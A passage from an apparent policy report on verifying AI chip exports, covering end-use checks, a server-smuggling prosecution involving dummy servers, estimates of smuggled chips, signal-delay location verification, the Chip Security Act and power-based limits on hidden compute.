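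Part of the improvement therefore came from replacing a direct check with an indirect one, in which a Ukrainian soldier scans the missile and an American office records the result. Ukraine depended on further deliveries, so it had a strong reason to keep good records, but also a reason not to report embarrassing losses unprompted. The fall from about 60% to 12% is good evidence that the two governments now share far more information about the weapons, but weaker evidence about how many of them an American has seen.

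The largest remaining gap involved weapons that other countries had received from the United States and passed on to Ukraine. The Pentagon's database had no inventory data for 30% of these items. The State and Defense Departments had no agreement to tell the responsible offices about approved transfers, so a legitimate shipment could leave one country's list without appearing on another's. An agreement on AI chips would face the same problem whenever a data centre legally sold its old hardware abroad. The verifier would need reports from both seller and buyer, or it could confuse permitted sales with thefts.

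### Who checks the buyers of chips?

For AI chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an item's location, user and use match what the exporter declared. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence, while the agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in the calendar year. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, too late to stop the export. The figures cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to firearms, and the agency's summary gives no failure rate to compare with Blue Lantern's.

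Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) put their number at 12 in June 2025. If that number was typical of the year, each officer made about 135 checks on average, or more than one every two working days, on top of travel and other duties. According to the text of a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), officers often cover several countries each, and dozens of countries have none. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO found that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered the Commerce Department's checks.

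Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the next budget would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. That figure may include jobs that the earlier count left out. Even 65 people could not regularly visit every place that holds American chips, so BIS would still have to choose which ones to visit.

A check also needs the host government's permission, because American officers have no right to enter a warehouse in another country. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, a host government has 60 days to allow a requested check. If it does not, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. If the government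 still has not allowed the check after another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the much stricter Entity List, whose members received only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025.

Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, testified that the agency added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China because checks were not scheduled in time. A delay is poor evidence that a particular company has diverted goods, because the Chinese ministry that arranges the checks may be slow for its own reasons. The agency can list a company without evidence of diversion if it cannot complete a check. This gives Chinese companies that want American goods a reason to press the ministry for inspections, much as an airline may press its government for a better aviation regulator, but it also penalizes innocent companies for the ministry's delays.

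How well the policy works now is in dispute. New Kerala (2026) reports that David Peters, who oversees export enforcement, told a congressional hearing he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for extended periods. He agreed that year-long delays would be unreasonable.

### Thousands of dummy servers

The largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending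 AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. According to the allegations, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

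Super Micro's compliance staff did become suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that they put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, with Chang arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

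The conspirators also filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the servers and showed them to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. They used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them to the dummies and their boxes. According to the indictment, Sun then lied to the inspecting officer.

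The checks on these servers included customer declarations, company holds, lease documents, a company audit and a government visit. They were far from independent, because the same insiders could weaken several of the company's checks, and the same stock of dummy servers was used for both the audit and the government visit.

An inspector who chose a few servers at random and insisted on switching them on would have exposed the fraud, because a non-working copy cannot perform a calculation. That test requires a site with enough power and an officer with the time and training to run it. Even a perfect inspection would have revealed the loss too late to prevent it, because the December visit took place about seven months after the $510 million of servers had gone to China.

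### How many chips get through?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and about 1.09 million. Because the chips differ in power, Epoch also converts the total into Nvidia H100 equivalents, which gives a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

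Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, it compiled cases from indictments and journalism involving about 157,000 chips that were allegedly diverted or unaccounted for. It then lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips by the number each was likely to sell, then added an estimate for chips that bypass dealers.

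The largest uncertainty is the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%, and it draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The effect on the result is large:

total smuggled = confirmed smuggled ÷ share detected

If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%. Investigators cannot work out the detection rate from the number of confirmed chips alone, because it also depends on how many were smuggled undetected.

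The estimate from the Chinese end was supposed to help with this, since it does not start from the detection rate. Its central figure is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the export end. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that they could overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong. Several cases also appear in both lists, so the two methods share some evidence. Epoch averages random draws from the two models, which gives a narrower range than either model alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are unrelated.

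Other published estimates do not settle the matter. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. Epoch based much of its model of the dealers on CNAS's, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

Trade statistics are a more independent source, because a smuggler who lies to the exporting country's customs office does not automatically falsify the importing country's records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

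Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University, treats the ten or more known schemes as a minimum for total smuggling. This holds for proven cases, since undetected ones can only add to the total. Epoch is more careful about allegations. It calls its list neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the cases and some of the chips may never have reached China. The true total is still almost certainly higher than the alleged one.

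Known cases can increase because enforcement has improved or because smuggling has grown. The BIS annual report presents an increase in indictments from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025 as proof of stronger enforcement, but more smuggling could also explain it. Known cases are also a biased sample. Dealers have to advertise to find customers, which makes them visible to journalists, whereas a government that imported chips for its own laboratories would not need to.

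### The right place, the wrong customer

Exported chips can be smuggled to another country, but they can also be misused without being moved. Avellar divides verification of chip exports into three tasks. End-location verification confirms that chips stay in authorised places. End-user verification confirms that the companies buying or using them are legitimate. End-use verification confirms that nobody uses their computing power for a forbidden purpose. Each check may provide very little evidence about the other two. For example, CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

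Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, raises doubts about both where its chips are and who uses them. It has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting cited by Epoch, but Nvidia's own count at the company's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The location of the other 50,000 or so is unclear, though Epoch says it is possible that none of them were smuggled.

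Megaspeed's ownership bears on who is using the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) cites reports that the company moved its ownership to a new Singaporean entity in November 2023, three weeks after Washington banned sales to companies with headquarters in China. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and almost no money. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of owners that may have ties to China. If the suspicions are correct, even a perfect count of the 86,000 remaining processors would confirm their location but miss the violation.

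Use is the hardest of the three to check. Avellar suggests checking a customer's stated plans against public evidence about its business. This might expose a furniture importer that orders a thousand AI servers, but it would not reveal what a genuine cloud company's customers run on its servers.

Avellar does not expect any of these checks to be impossible to evade. They can still be worthwhile if they make smuggling more expensive. They can also be combined, so that a suspicious result from a cheap remote check prompts a visit.

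### Who pays the auditor?

BIS has so few officers that it already depends on companies to check their own customers. A company that discovers a diversion may lose a large sale, and in the Super Micro case the people accused of defeating the audits were senior staff who wanted the sales. Information from customers is no more reliable. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) observes that many compliance audits rely on customers' statements about themselves, which will be false if the customer is a smuggler.

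An outside auditor hired by the exporter could lose its next contract if its findings stop exports, so it may be less independent than it seems. The importer-paid auditors that Grunewald proposes would also be tempted to go easy, since an importer with something to hide would look for the most lenient firm.

The condition for deterring a chip buyer also applies to an auditor. Suppose a false report would keep a client worth $1 million, and losing accreditation would cost the firm $20 million in business from its other clients. The firm would expect to lose more than it gained by lying if BIS would catch more than about 5% of false reports. If the firm had only that one client and would lose just $1 million, BIS would have to catch more than half. These sums are invented, but they suggest that BIS should prefer auditors with many clients and refuse to accredit one that depends on a single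 importer.

BIS could further reduce the auditors' conflict of interest by choosing the auditor for each importer and collecting the fees itself, so that firms could not win more work by being lenient. It would also have to reinspect some of the audited sites, which would take far fewer officers than inspecting them all, but those officers would need to be able to tell a real server from a dummy.

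### When the government is the one that cheats

The chip cases involve companies and brokers, and the governments of the countries the chips pass through often have no interest in protecting those involved. The arms programmes provide some evidence about governments. According to GAO, by February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners might have broken their promises about American weapons. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019.

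Many of the other incidents may have been minor or innocent. But GAO found that the State Department could not show it had decided whether most of them met the legal test for reporting. The department also had not shared its findings with the American officials abroad who could have acted on them. Staff overseas told GAO they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to pass on. More inspectors would not solve this problem, because somebody had already noticed a possible violation in these cases and the information stalled inside the verifier's own government. An AI agreement would need to specify who must report a suspicious finding, to whom and by when, and who decides whether it is a violation.

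Sales to a rival are closer to what an AI agreement would involve. Legis1 reports that officials confirmed at a congressional hearing in July 2026 that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China under American licences. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the licence conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China. The Unverified List gives Washington some leverage, because being listed can make American goods harder to obtain. That leverage shrinks if the buyer's government wants its companies to use domestic chips. China has already restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington was willing to allow Nvidia to sell there.

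A state would also be much better at deception than the smugglers. Sun and his partner moved the stickers by hand in a rented warehouse, in front of a camera they did not control. A complicit government could order better copies from a factory, and it would control the cameras and the police. The arms and chip programmes have caught smugglers who made mistakes, but they have had almost no practice against such a government.

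## Can remote location checks replace trust in the receiving state?

Nearly every check on exported weapons and chips depends on the host country, which must admit inspectors or honestly report its own counts. Location verification, which confirms where a chip is after its sale, could reduce that dependence. The method researchers favour measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. This can show that the chip is not in some distant country without a visit or a regulator's report, but it cannot show who controls or uses the chip. A clean result is also more convincing when the suspect is a smuggler than when it is a government.

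### Timing a reply

The verifier first chooses landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. One of them sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never sent before, and starts a clock. The chip uses its private key to sign the number digitally and sends the signature back. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks that the signature came from that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

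The time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. A verifier that makes no assumptions about the cable can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which gives a limit of 1,500 km for the same reply.

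The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the server, the cable between them is 300 km long, and the chip needs 4 milliseconds to produce its signature. The signal spends 3 milliseconds in the cable, so the whole exchange takes 7, and the formula gives a limit of 700 km. A slow reply is therefore poor evidence that a chip is far away. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, because heavy traffic can only delay a signal. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

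This method cannot identify an address. If a chip is known only to be within 1,000 km of one server, it could be anywhere in an area of more than 3 million square kilometres, about the size of India. A second server narrows the search. If two servers are 1,200 km apart, and the chip is within 700 km of one and 600 km of the other, it must be where the circles overlap, in a strip about 100 km wide and 500 km long. That may be enough to identify a country, but the strip could contain dozens of data centres.

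The verifier can run the check without an intermediary, but the check is still indirect because the verifier must infer the chip's location from delay. That inference depends partly on physics, which no government can change, and partly on the assumption that only the chip holds its key.

The method also needs some cooperation from the owner, who has to connect the chip and let the messages through. IAPS, which proposed such a system in 2024, stressed that it would let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, and would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". In practice, the verifier may still have to trust an intermediary. The chipmaker installs the keys, writes the software and might run the servers, so a Chinese verifier checking American chips would have to trust an American company.

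### Near and distant borders

A chip's reply is more useful when the server is far from the country the verifier wants to rule out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest province of China, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 12 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if its signals travel at the full speed of light. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip might need longer than that to produce its signature. The verifier can shorten the signal's trip by moving its server closer to the data centre, but the time limit still depends on the server's distance from the border.

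IAPS distinguished two problems. In the "anti-smuggling" problem, the verifier wants to know only that a chip is outside certain restricted countries. In the "general" problem, it wants to find the chip wherever it is. IAPS thought chipmakers should probably add a solution to the anti-smuggling problem as soon as possible, while the general problem still needed research. Its case study used real signal times to examine Japan and China, which have a sea between them.

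The buyer of the 10,000 chips promised not to pass them on to any other state, including its neighbours, which is a broader promise than keeping them out of China. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, are separated by a strait about a kilometre wide, and a signal in fibre makes the round trip in a hundredth of a millisecond. That is too short for any practical timing test to tell which side a chip is on. Measuring signal delay is therefore more useful for checking compliance with an American export rule aimed at a few distant countries than for verifying a general guarantee of domestic control.

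Repeated measurements can reveal some of what a single one misses. If a chip's fastest reply has taken 5 milliseconds for a year and suddenly takes 9, somebody may have moved the chip. IAPS warns that a change in the data centre's connections could have the same effect, so the jump is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove diversion.

### How signal delay compares with other methods

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, discussed its study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. The study compares five families of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation itself includes three techniques, which differ greatly in precision according to the figures IAPS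 gave in 2024:

| Technique | How it finds the chip | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Equipment with the chip receives satellite signals and reports a position | 3 to 100 metres |
| Network-based | Equipment with the chip reports nearby transmitters or connections whose positions are known | 50 to 500 metres |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km |

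Researchers trust the least precise of the three techniques most. The other two rely on a position or a reading reported by the owner's equipment, and IAPS considers both easy to falsify. GPS signals also penetrate data centre walls poorly. A verifier that needs to know only which country a chip is in would do better with the least precise technique, because it is harder to fake.

CSET's researchers require a location verification method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their judgement, only physical inspections and signal delay currently meet all four criteria. Other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, so that companies could adopt a better one if it becomes available.

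The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than remote location checks in any scenario. One likely reason is that every inspection needs people and travel, while a server that has timed one chip can time another for almost nothing.

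A result that holds in every scenario is reassuring, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how they would adapt. But if all 10 million simulations share a mistaken assumption, their agreement does not correct it. Chips detected per dollar is also only one measure of success. Suppose $1 million spent on measuring signal delay exposed 100 diverted chips, and $10 million spent on inspections exposed 500. Measuring signal delay would be twice as cost-effective, but a verifier that used nothing else would find 400 fewer chips than inspectors would. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

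CSET and IAPS expect location checks mainly to produce leads for investigators, who could start with chips that responded from the wrong region or not at all. Smugglers would also have to spend money to evade the checks, which might deter some of them, though Feldgoise considers the size of that effect unknowable.

In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers could not have signed a reply, whatever their labels. If every genuine chip had been required to reply from Southeast Asia by a set date, thousands of missing replies could have alerted investigators months before the December inspection. But the deadline would have had to allow for shipping and installation, so the first chips could already have reached China before anyone became suspicious.

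### What a correct location leaves open

A reply from the expected location shows that the chip was there and switched on at that moment, but not who had it. The licensed owner may have sold it to a nearby company, or thieves may have moved it to another building in the same city. Inspections and domestic registries are better suited to finding out who holds it.

Location is even weaker evidence about use, because a chip's response time to a landmark server is the same whoever is renting it. Location checks could even increase remote use by forbidden customers, who have more reason to rent chips when smuggling them is harder.

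A missing response to a location check is harder to interpret than a late one. The chip may be in a warehouse, under repair, switched off to save power, or working in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. It may also be in another country. IAPS compares location checks with the registers that mobile networks use to refuse stolen phones. The comparison is helpful but makes location checks look more effective than they are, because a phone that cannot join a network has lost most of its value, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train a model without an outside connection.

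A chip's silence is weaker evidence of a sale when many chips are silent for ordinary reasons. Suppose that about 200 of the 10,000 chips (2%) are normally out of contact. If the buyer secretly sold 300 chips that then stopped responding, the number out of contact would rise to nearly 500 and the verifier would notice. If it sold 20, the number would rise to about 220, which is within normal variation. To catch small losses, the agreement would need a deadline like the one for absent robots, by which the owner must reconnect every silent chip or show it to an inspector. The remote check would then still depend on inspections, though far fewer of them.

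Investigating false alerts would also take staff. If a system covered a million chips and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each month, it would produce 12,000 false alerts a year, more than six times the number of end-use checks that BIS made in fiscal year 2025. Many alerts would come from the same few buildings, for example after a cable fault, so officials would not need to make 12,000 visits. But a government that bought the servers without hiring more investigators might end up with alerts that nobody investigated.

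### A smuggler and a state

The inference depends on the chip's key staying secret. If the key leaks, the server can still time a reply but cannot confirm which chip sent it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each processor by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but even a perfect score on 100 chips would be compatible with a 3% error rate, or 300 mistakes in a fleet of 10,000.

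IAPS judged in 2024 that combining signal delay with a central registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents. It also said that technically advanced opponents could still manipulate the method.

A clean result should therefore reassure a verifier less when the suspect is a government than when it is a smuggling company. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 10% chance that somebody has moved chips to a forbidden country, and that honest buyers pass the location check 95% of the time. If a smuggling company would pass only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.6%. If a government that had organised the transfer would pass half the time, a clean result lowers it only to 5.5%. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a test of the method against a state.

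Location checks can replace trust in a government's competence more easily than trust in its intentions. A government that intends to comply but has only two inspectors and an out-of-date registry could offer timed replies from its chips as evidence that few had gone abroad, and the verifier would not have to rely on its paperwork. If the verifier suspects a government of cheating, the replies would be useful mainly for choosing which data centres to inspect. A CSIS study of AI export policy asked whether embedded technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement. On present evidence, they can help direct enforcement, but inspectors still have to visit the data centres.

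### What would it cost?

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system to counter smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers near the world's main data centres, at roughly $25,000 per server. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the verifier might not need to install its own.

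Spread over a million chips, even the highest of these figures comes to $12.50 per chip per year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a case in which more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million, or roughly $35,000 each, so the landmark servers would be cheap compared with the chips. Operators would also have to connect secure systems to an outside server and account for chips that failed to answer, and these estimates leave out most of that work.

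Chipmakers object to the cost of location checks and also question whether they are feasible. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome", and wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the legislation, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

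Some of the disagreement about feasibility comes from people discussing different systems. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking at scale infeasible, partly because officials would need to interpret each chip's surroundings. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that can show where a chip goes. Occasionally checking that a chip is not in China is much less technically demanding than tracking every chip and its user in real time. It may not need new hardware either. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, but James Petrie, a security researcher quoted by Transformer, points out that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought a software update could take as little as six months.

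### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that its maker or a foreign government could use to spy on the owner or switch the device off. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator complained of "serious security issues" and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and argued that both were bad ideas.

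The accusation came while US officials were openly discussing location tracking. The White House's AI Action Plan had called that month for the government to explore it, and a senior official confirmed discussions of possible software or hardware changes in Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China offered no public proof that the H20 contained a hidden shutdown function, but it had good reason to think that American officials wanted to know where such chips were.

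Supporters of location checks answer that timing a chip's reply does not require any power to disable the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours the legislation, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The clause it quotes is narrower, stating only that the bill must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That does not necessarily prevent a company from adding a kill switch, and a later Congress could require one.

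The 2024 IAPS proposal gives foreign buyers another reason for caution. It suggests that regulators could eventually use location information for "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. A state could accept the timing check without accepting region locking, but it would have the same worry as the buyer of the robots, since a later update could add a shutdown function to software accepted only for timing replies.

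Privacy is a smaller but real problem. A timed reply contains nothing about the data a chip is processing and locates the chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. A commercial cloud company may publish more than that on its website. An army would be more concerned, because regular replies also show how many chips are switched on in a region and when. IAPS lists detecting large active clusters as one possible use of the method, since they might be training AI models. A system presented to a buyer as a location check could therefore also give the verifier a rough picture of the buyer's computing activity.

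Nvidia worries that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. CAIS Action Fund predicts the opposite effect, because BIS could approve more exports if it could detect diversion better. Both effects are plausible, and buyers may differ in how they react. The companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that agreed to strict security and reporting conditions in 2025 evidently preferred supervised chips to no chips. China became suspicious of the H20 before any American law required the chip to report its location, so omitting location checks would not necessarily restore China's trust.

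### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group later introduced a House version. The original bill gave exporters 180 days to comply. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 instead gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

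The March text does not require signal delay. A mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. According to Newsroom America, companies' own attestations would too. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so the law could produce anything from cryptographic checks on every chip to a signed statement from the exporter. Such a statement would add little to the end-user certificates governments already collect. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would let a dishonest owner prepare for them.

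The mechanism's stated purpose is to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether anyone has illegally diverted a product to "destinations of concern". Congress would therefore be addressing smuggling, the easier problem. A chip that moved from one permitted country to another might never trigger an alert, even if the first country had promised to keep it.

Lawmakers then tried to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). *New export controls put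 on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the momentum partly to criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls.

A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. If the final version keeps the one-year deadline, exporters might not have to use any tracking mechanism until late 2027. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Lawmakers evidently did not expect tracking to reveal who was using a chip from abroad.

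Data-centre operators can choose to install Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* asked the company in October about possible uses of the software. Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement chip tracking, which goes further than anything the company has said publicly about meeting the proposed requirements.

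Optional software could help an honest buyer show that its chips are where they are supposed to be, but a smuggler would not install it. As long as few buyers use the software, its absence is almost no evidence of smuggling, because most buyers without it are honest. If nearly every honest buyer ran it, a refusal would be a reason to inspect. A seller could make its use that widespread without waiting for Congress by making the software a condition of the next shipment.

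## Can outside signs reveal what AI chips are computing?

A chip can be in the right country, in its owner's data centre, and still be doing work that an agreement forbids. Several proposed agreements would limit large training runs but allow ordinary use, such as a finished model answering questions or writing code. Both run on the same chips in the same buildings. Measurements from outside can put an upper limit on estimates of how much computing a site has done, and in recent experiments they usually revealed training that nobody had tried to hide. If a state is hiding training, testing records of the computing itself is more promising, but most of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

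### From satellite images to network cables

| Sign | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists, and its rough size | Which chips are inside, and whether they are on |
| Grid connection | The most power the site can take from the grid | How much it takes, and whether it has its own generators |
| Cooling and waste heat | Roughly how much electricity the site uses | What the electricity is for |
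| Power meter | How much energy the chips use, and how this varies | How many operations they performed, and why |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one task | What the task is, if the traffic is encrypted |

A verifier can photograph a site without permission, but it usually needs the prover's help to install a meter or monitor the network inside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Measuring cooling adds little information if the verifier already has a trusted power reading, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

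### A site drawing 100 megawatts

Power use can be converted into a rough amount of computing:

operations = (site power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead, the site can run about 71,000 chips. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed (its utilisation), together they perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days.

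Those figures suit Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. For the newer GB300, reasonable round figures are 2 kilowatts and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The site could run only 50,000 of these chips, but they would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. A verifier that knew the site's power use but not its chips would therefore be uncertain about the number of operations by a factor of nearly two, even before allowing for differences in utilisation.

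The estimate can still show that a site is too small to complete some training runs alone in a given time. In 2023 the United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, but it dropped the threshold in January 2025. Under these assumptions, the 100-megawatt site could pass that threshold in 40 days with H100s or 23 days with GB300s. A 10-megawatt site could not reach it in 90 days with either chip unless it worked with other sites.

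The estimate does not show what the computing was for. The larger site might have spent 90 days training one model, or answering questions from millions of people. Verifiers could use the figure almost unchanged to check a limit on total computing, but they would need more evidence to check a limit on training.

### How much computing could a power meter miss?

Even the total is uncertain if the operator wants to mislead the verifier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a chip could do without its energy use looking suspicious. They assumed that the verifier had a perfect meter and that the operator really had done the work it declared. The energy then has three parts:

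energy used = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The verifier sees only total energy use. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, the energy needed for one operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on how precisely the chip represented numbers. Even when the verifier knew the precision of the declared work, the energy per operation could vary by a factor of two. The verifier therefore has to accept a fairly high reading as honest, which leaves a dishonest operator some energy for undeclared work.

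Suppose a chip at top speed could do 100 units of declared work in some period. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out 116 units of hidden work alongside a smaller amount of declared work. The hidden work can exceed 100 units because the chip can process less precise numbers twice as fast. The 116 is a cautious upper limit that the operator might never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41 units on a real chip in a test.

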